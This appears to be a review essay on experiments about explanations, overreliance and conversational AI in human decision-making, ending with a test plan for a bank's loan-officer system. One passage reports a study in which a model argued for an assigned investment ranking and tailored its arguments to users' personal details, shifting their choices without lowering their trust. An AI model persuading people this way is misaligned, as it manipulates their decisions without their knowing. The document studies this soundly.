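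*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), found a similar effect with more recent explanations, written in fluent prose. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether sellers' prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which assessed each car from its photographs and specifications and was wrong about four of them. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

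| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The explanations increased correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, which they measure by whether the final decision was correct. But the table shows that the whole gain came from participants following right advice more often, and there is no sign that they became better at spotting errors. The small drop in rejecting wrong advice could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with explanations reducing the odds of catching an error by 31% or raising them by 20%.

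Participants would have done better by always following the system. Even the group with the most information was right in only 66.9% of its decisions, while the system was right in 75%. Overall, participants overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice. The experiment had no group that decided alone, so it can't show whether participants would have done worse without the system.

Half the participants also saw the system's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether these two assessments agreed or not. Participants nevertheless took agreement as confirmation, and showing them the assessments reduced their rejection rate for wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. A bank should therefore be careful about displaying several scores that support the same conclusion, unless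 it has checked that errors are less likely when the scores agree.

Reviews of many experiments also find little average benefit. According to Mishra and colleagues, one meta-analysis of earlier studies found that AI advice improved performance but that explanations added nothing. Another, published by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, covered 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two would have done better alone. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes its conclusion that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. Explanations may still help in some tasks despite these averages, so a buyer needs to know what those tasks have in common.

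### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that people often follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they tested this with mazes, because they could make a maze harder without changing the kind of explanation. Participants had to find which of four exits a path led to. The system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

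In the first of five studies, 340 people solved mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, with or without the highlighted path. The explanations reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes. Checking whether the path crosses a wall is much easier than searching for the exit of a large maze, but it saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help.

In later studies, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to read. A path described in words ("left, up, right") took more work than a highlighted one, because participants had to trace it on the maze themselves. Participants also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

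If 5% of the advice a loan officer receives is wrong and each check takes four minutes, she spends an average of 80 minutes checking for every error she can find. If explanations reduce each check to 30 seconds, she spends 10 minutes. If only 1% of the advice is wrong, even the 30-second checks take 50 minutes per error, and her employer may not give her that much time.

#### Making users think first

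Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated system suggested replacements and correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they had to choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

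| | No advice | Immediate explanation | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The designs reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done slightly worse when the advice was right. Even with these designs, people given wrong advice did much worse than people given no advice. These results combine the three designs, which didn't differ significantly. They therefore don't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. Every group with advice also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show what the explanations contributed.

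Users may also resist such designs. Participants found them more complex than immediate explanations, and those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The benefit was less consistent for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, these people found the right ingredient more often, but didn't significantly improve at the full task, which also required choosing the best substitute. A bank that wants officers to record their own view first should therefore also test the design on officers who don't enjoy such work, and measure how much correct advice they reject.

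### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

Fok and Weld offer a general account of these results, arguing that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the user verify the advice, and that most explanations don't help with this. For example, anyone can check a path drawn through a maze, and a quoted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born. Highlighting the cheerful phrases in a film review shows what the system relied on, but the user still has to read the rest to check whether the reviewer liked the film.

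One review sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the system's advice. In all five where it did, people using the system outperformed both people working alone and the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, showed such a gain, but people did as well when they saw only the advice and the system's confidence in it, without an explanation.

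This pattern is less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. Two of the five successes involved interactive explanations. The other three, in which explanations were shown once, were a trivia game, questions answered from Wikipedia, and the mazes. The trivia result is also in doubt, because an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, counted the same study among those in which the system would have done better alone.

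The maze studies support the account most directly, because they varied the effort needed to check the AI's answers and over-reliance changed as predicted. They also made checking unusually easy, since every wrong answer came with a path that went through a wall. A feature attribution for a wrong credit score has no such visible error. The car experiment also fits the account, because a fluent argument that a price is reasonable contains little that the reader can use to verify the claim.

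The meal experiment shows that being able to verify the advice isn't always enough. The explanation listed the ingredients the system had recognised, and the advice was wrong only when the system had missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Participants could have discovered this in a few seconds by comparing the list with the photograph, but those who were immediately shown the explanation still followed the wrong advice 64% of the time. Users also need a reason to check and enough knowledge to recognise a mistake.

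For many decisions, nobody can verify the advice when it is given, but an explanation can help people check the facts the model used. No explanation can show a loan officer today whether an applicant will repay next year. If her screen shows that the second missed payment dates from March and links to the account record, though, she can find out in seconds whether the bank recorded it wrongly. A bar showing that missed payments contributed 1.6 to the log-odds doesn't help her do that. The bank can test the screen with the link by including cases with data errors, but the results won't show whether officers can spot a bad prediction based on correct data.

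When a system recommends one of several options, evidence for that option alone may not show that it is the best. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that recommends the nearest of three exits from a maze. A path to that exit shows a person that she can reach it, but she needs the shortest path to each exit to see that it is the nearest. They haven't tested this prediction. A program that recommends an airport to a crew could also show the flight time and weather for the alternatives.

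Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because even an unfaithful explanation can help someone verify an answer. The path through the maze, for example, is useful however the system found it. Refusal letters and audits still require a faithful account of the computation, so a buyer may need both that account and evidence the officer can check.

### From online workers to professionals

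Most of these experiments used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. A doctor knows more about her patients than an online worker knows about carbohydrates, and she has stronger reasons to avoid mistakes. Experiments with professionals show that these advantages don't reliably protect them from bad advice, although both should help them catch it.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models they used were systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The models' explanations were heat maps of the X-rays.

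| | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, advice only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, advice only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased models harmed decisions far more than the standard models improved them. Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance, so a hospital can't rely on heat maps to alert its doctors to a biased model.

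Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. This experiment tested advice without explanations, so it doesn't show whether experts benefit more from explanations.

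The intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patients described on a computer. AI suggestions strongly influenced their doses, but adding a simple list of important features didn't increase that influence. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI advice, 87.7% with advice, and 88.5% with advice and a heat map, but the last increase wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons worked under these conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

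Common explanations therefore seem to add little to the advice itself for professionals too, and don't seem to reveal its errors reliably. But the percentages from online workers don't carry over to professionals. Online workers followed wrong advice 64% of the time, and nurses might do so much more or less often. Professionals may also reject good advice. Simkute concludes from a literature review that experts either over-rely on AI systems or refuse to use them.

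Over-reliance may be worse in workplaces than in the experiments with online workers, where between 16% and 35% of the advice was wrong. Errors are usually rarer in workplaces, so users have less reason to check.

There is less evidence on time pressure. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as the maze studies suggest, a shorter deadline should make them check less. The effect may differ from person to person. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment under time pressure by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people who over-relied on AI used the various kinds of assistance differently from those who didn't.

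A hospital that gives its doctors two minutes per patient should impose the same limit in the test and include the usual interruptions. It should also run a longer trial in which wrong advice is as rare as it will be on the ward. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, each group must make about 5,000 decisions to include 100 made with wrong advice. Few hospitals can run a trial that large before buying the system, but they can keep testing afterwards by adding past cases with known errors to training sessions and recording how often doctors catch the errors.

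## Testing whether being able to ask questions helps

Suppose a loan officer reads that an applicant's missed payments led to a refusal. The explanation doesn't show whether the bank recorded the payments correctly. If she can ask for the dates, she may discover a mistake. Being able to ask questions can therefore help more than a single explanation, but only if she thinks of the question, gets an answer that reveals the mistake, and acts on it.

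Researchers have measured three results of such dialogues, which are easy to confuse: whether users feel that they understand the system, whether they can predict its advice in new cases, and whether they make better decisions. The officer may be confident that she understands the system and correctly predict that it will refuse anyone with two missed payments. She will still make the wrong decision about this applicant if one of those missed payments was a clerical error.

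### Understanding more without deciding better

He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared explanations shown on a dashboard with explanations given by a conversational assistant. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But users of both interfaces clearly over-relied on the system, and a version of the assistant built on a large language model increased this over-reliance.

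He and Aishwarya suggest that both interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more fully than they do. This would explain why better understanding didn't protect users from over-reliance, but it is an interpretation that the comparison didn't test separately. A bank that tested only its officers' understanding would have chosen the assistant, possibly in the version that produced the most over-reliance.

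*Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People who weren't AI experts first saw a static explanation, such as a heat map. Some then discussed it with EMCEE, a system built for such conversations, and others with LLaVA-1.5, a general model that handles images and text. A control group got more time with the static explanation. Decisions became more accurate after a conversation with either system, but people who had used EMCEE reported a greater gain in understanding than both other groups. People's sense of how much they had learned was therefore a poor guide to which conversation had helped their decisions.

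The control group is useful because a conversation also makes people spend longer on a case, and the extra time alone could change their ratings. After looking at the static explanations for longer, the control group rated them as less useful and harder to use.

Ratings can also rise because an answer looks easy to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbot answers with citations, with program code, and with neither. Average reliability ratings were 2.60 with citations, 2.40 with code and 1.10 with neither. Citations also improved people's understanding of the system, but code didn't do so significantly. A citation helps an officer catch an error only if she opens it, and she may trust the answer more just because the citation is there.

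### Asking instead of searching

Dialogue has a clearer advantage when the user needs to find a fact, as in the comparison of TalkToModel with a dashboard. Figliè and colleagues tested whether dialogue also helps with harder decisions. They gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard, both with the same factory data. Each manager completed three tasks, beginning with finding the day with the lowest energy consumption.

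| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance. Chatbot users reported less mental effort, but that advantage shrank as the tasks got harder. Figliè and colleagues suggest this happened because a dashboard keeps many facts in view at once, whereas chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. Another possible explanation is that everyone did the easiest task first, so dashboard users had had time to learn how to use the dashboard before they reached the hardest one.

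The experiment didn't measure over-reliance, because the managers were looking up data, not judging a recommendation. They did say whether they would act on the interface's information alone, and the two groups' answers didn't differ reliably. A hospital could conclude only that a doctor using its ward software may find it quicker to ask for one patient's last blood pressure, but will probably need the table on the screen to compare five patients.

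An assistant can also help people organise what they have already found. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) tested an assistant called SERA, which summarises the user's own notes on request and then asks what they still need to know. In the main experiment, 54 people chose between two options after uncovering facts about each. They lost 3 points for each fact they uncovered and earned 50 for choosing the better option. A third had no assistant, a third got short summaries of the gist, and a third got detailed summaries.

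People with SERA chose the better option more often, especially when important facts appeared in random order. Short summaries had a further advantage when the order was random, but overall accuracy didn't differ between short and detailed summaries. People who got short summaries were still more confident. Short summaries didn't clearly help people stop searching at the right time. Of the people who got them, 44.4% stopped within the best range, compared with 41.7% of those who got detailed summaries.

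People with SERA also found substantially more facts, which may explain much of their success. SERA gave no recommendation, and its users could check each summary against the facts on the screen. The result therefore supports helping officers with their own evidence, but it can't show how they would respond to a wrong recommendation.

### Arguments fitted to the user

In a conversation, the system can learn about the user and adapt its arguments to her. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) studied how this affects people in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, in which 240 participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 and could then change it. The researchers chose companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, and assigned the model a ranking to argue for regardless of the participant's own.

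For half the participants, the model linked its arguments to personal details such as their occupation, income, household and values, while keeping the recommendation, evidence and order of arguments the same. This raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and their new rankings tended to be closer to the model's. Participants noticed that the model had influenced them more, but their ratings of its correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness didn't detectably change. Adapting the model's style to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings.

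This result shows that a system can change decisions by presenting the same evidence differently, and that a survey of trust would not detect the effect. It isn't evidence of over-reliance, because there was no correct ranking. Suppose a bank's assistant knows that an officer's branch is behind on its lending target and mentions the target when recommending an approval, though the target has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay. The bank should prevent the assistant from using such information, or test whether officers decide the same cases differently when the assistant uses it.

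### When the system asks the questions

#### Questions about what the user wants

A system that answers free-form questions sometimes has to ask one itself, for example to find out which applicant the officer means. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such clarifying questions affect what people do with the answer. The study recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it proposed a plan.

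Two of each participant's three plans broke a stated requirement. In one case, the assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommended a self-install lock that would arrive in two weeks, although the instructions required installation within one week. Participants could find every fault by comparing the plan with a list of requirements on the same screen.

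| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Plans followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |

People who were asked clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and made fewer requests to change a plan to suit their preferences. But they also felt less need to double-check, and accepted more faulty plans. They were most likely to miss a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those plans, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly from the other group's.

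Two causes could produce this pattern, and Zheng and colleagues can't separate them. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, or a plan may look right to them because it follows their stated preference. Either way, the bank's testers should look most closely at the subjects the system asks the officer about. If it asks her which repayment period the applicant prefers, she may be less likely to notice that the proposed period breaks a lending rule.

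#### Questions that make the user think

A system can instead question the user about its advice. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this in 2023 by presenting the same causal explanations either as statements or as questions. People who got questions were better at judging whether the information was logically valid. In Fischer and colleagues' example of the two formats, the system either tells the user that a patient has a certain disease because of a symptom or asks whether someone with that symptom necessarily has the disease.

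The result is encouraging, but many wrong recommendations contain no logical flaw. If the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment, the refusal follows logically from the false record. An officer would need a question that prompts her to check the evidence, such as "Does the account history confirm both missed payments?"

Related tests have had mixed results. Fischer and colleagues report that an educational chatbot that used Socratic questioning improved students' critical reflection compared with ordinary chatbots, but better reflection doesn't necessarily lead to correct decisions. In 2023, Federico Cabitza and colleagues gave doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis. The doctors valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions, but their accuracy hardly improved. Hospitals should be wary of that combination, since confident doctors may be less willing to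 reconsider.

### How often people ask

Being able to ask questions only helps users who ask them. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by the finance company NerdWallet of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI. One in five had acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question. Some of the others may not have asked one either, but waited or looked elsewhere instead.

In the clarifying-questions experiment, participants who wanted to change a plan had to write what they would say to the assistant, and 131 of the 180 did so at least once. When the assistant had asked no questions and the plan was faulty, they wrote a request 61% of the time. The request named the fault in 38% of cases and asked the assistant to check a requirement in only 4%. Most people who raised the fault had therefore found it before they wrote anything, and they seldom used the conversation to look for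 errors.

Suspicion alone rarely led to a useful request. At the end of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 84 cases people said they had suspected a problem without identifying it, but in 90% of those cases they had left the faulty part unchanged, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing. These answers rely on memory, and some people may have claimed a suspicion in hindsight. If the answers are roughly right, a button labelled "Check this against my requirements" might help more than an empty text box.

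Explanations and sources can both make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, according to a 2025 finding by Kim and colleagues, reported by Zheng and colleagues. Explanations can also increase reliance, whereas sources can help people reject incorrect answers. Fewer questions may therefore be a good sign if a source has already settled the matter, but a bad one if a fluent explanation has only made it seem settled.

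SERA's users requested an average of about 1.6 summaries per decision, and those who described themselves as more rational decision-makers tended to request more. The evidence for that link is weak because there were only 36 users. But if it holds among loan officers, a text box for questions will mostly help those who already think carefully.

People can also ask a question and still accept a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues planted false information in the answers that GPT-4 gave to 77 people who were ranking survival items, summarising an article and planning a trip. Some of those who relied too much on the model hesitated, asked a follow-up question and then adopted the false information anyway. The researchers had told participants to use the model and had set time limits that made the tasks hard to finish without it, which probably encouraged reliance. A bank that requires its officers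 to use a system and counts their cases per hour creates similar pressure.

### Why the results differ

Some experiments have found that conversation helps people rely on AI advice more appropriately. Rahman and colleagues cite one in which it did this better than static explanations, and two in which people relied too much on conversational systems that were wrong. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain the mixed results, but no experiment described here varied all of these factors together.

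The task matters because a user looking for a fact already knows what to ask, while a user trying to catch wrong advice has to guess where the mistake is. The researchers supplied the questions for TalkToModel's users, but a loan officer has to notice that a payment date is worth asking about.

Whether the officer can check the answer also matters. SERA's users had the original facts beside the summary. If the officer asks a model why it refused an applicant, and it accurately repeats a false record that the applicant missed two payments, the answer may seem to confirm the record. People often ignore evidence even when it is available. In the clarifying-questions experiment, participants opened a source for fewer than half of the plans. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a claim that contradicted its source.

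Whether the officer or the system asks the first question may affect how much checking the officer thinks is necessary. An officer who asks a question has decided that something is unclear, but one who has just answered the system's questions may feel that the work is done.

Finally, the participants had little at stake. Zheng and colleagues promised £0.20 for careful answers, and nobody had to use the lock they chose. In the maze experiments, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more. A doctor responsible for a patient may therefore ask more questions than these participants did, if she has time.

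### A test plan

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a question box helps its officers reject wrong advice. For each wrong recommendation in the test, the box can help only if several things happen in turn:

share corrected through asking = a × b × c × d

Here a is the share of cases in which the officer asks anything, b the share of those in which a question concerns the fault, c the share of those questions whose answers reveal it, and d the share of revealed faults that lead her to reject the advice. With invented values of 40%, 50%, 90% and 75%, the result is 13.5%. Perfect answers would raise it only to 15%. If the screen showed the crucial fact automatically, a and b would no longer matter and the result could reach 67.5%, provided that officers paid as much attention to a fact they hadn't requested. The 13.5% overstates the benefit, because officers would have rejected some of that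 advice anyway.

#### Planting the faults

For each fault in the test, the tester should write down beforehand which question would expose it.

| Fault in the recommendation | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The bank recorded a payment as missed by mistake | When was each missed payment due, and when did it arrive? |
| The recommended loan breaks a lending rule | Which rules did the system check? |
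| The applicant is unlike anyone in the training data | How many similar applicants did the model learn from? |
| The data are correct but the prediction is wrong | None |

The last row is a check. Officers cannot uncover such an error on the day by asking questions. If those with the question box reject more of this advice too, they may just have become more sceptical, and they would then probably follow less of the right advice as well. Some faults should also concern subjects the system asks the officer about, since the smart-lock example suggests she will examine those less closely.

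#### Choosing the comparison

The bank should assign officers at random to at least three groups, all of which get the advice and the same explanation. The first group gets nothing more. The second can also ask questions. The third instead gets the account records and the lending rules, with as much time per case as the second. Without the third group, the bank can't tell whether any improvement came from asking questions or from spending longer thinking.

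A fourth group could choose questions from a fixed menu. If the menu works as well as the text box, the bank can buy the simpler system. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) similarly compares conversational help with fixed questions and answers, and separately measures understanding of the model, identification of its errors and accuracy of predictions.

#### Logging what happens

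The log should include the questions and answers, the records the officer opened, how long she took and what she decided, so that the tester can find where the process failed.

| What the log shows for a wrong recommendation | What to change |
|---|---|
| The officer asked nothing | Display the fact unasked, or prompt her to check it |
| She asked about something else | Suggest questions suited to the case |
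| She asked the right question, but the answer hid the fault | Repair the system |
| The answer revealed the fault, but she followed the advice | Look at her training, workload and freedom to disagree |

The bank shouldn't judge the question box by comparing cases where officers asked questions with cases where they didn't. The invented results below, for 200 decisions in each group where the advice was wrong, show why.

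| Group | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Explanation and question box | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| Explanation and raw evidence | 80 of 200 (40%) |

In the second group, officers asked a question in 80 cases and rejected the advice in 48 of them, or 60%. In the other 120 cases, they rejected it 16 times, or 13%. This gap probably overstates how much asking helped, because the group as a whole did only seven points better than officers who couldn't ask. Many of those who asked were probably suspicious already and would have rejected the advice without an answer.

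The seven-point difference could also be due to chance. The bank would need about 650 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The 15-point advantage of the raw evidence is much less likely to be due to chance. If it held up, the bank would do better to link each reason to the account records than to pay for a system that answers questions.

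#### Measuring understanding separately

After the last case, the tester can ask officers to rate how well they understand the system and to predict its advice on ten new applications. She can also use a check from Xuan and colleagues, who asked participants whether an explanation could answer each of four questions, including some it couldn't. If an officer thinks a list of reasons can show whether the applicant would repay after clearing a debt, she has misunderstood it, even if she rates her own understanding highly.

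Officers may also ask more questions in a test than they will at work, because the box is new and they know someone is watching. Participants in the clarifying-questions experiment finished in a median of 17 minutes, and Liu and colleagues' sessions took about an hour and a half, so neither was long enough to show whether people keep asking. The bank should count questions per 100 applications in the first week and again after three months. If the rate has fallen from 40 to 5, officers no longer use the system as they did in the original test, and the bank should repeat the test.
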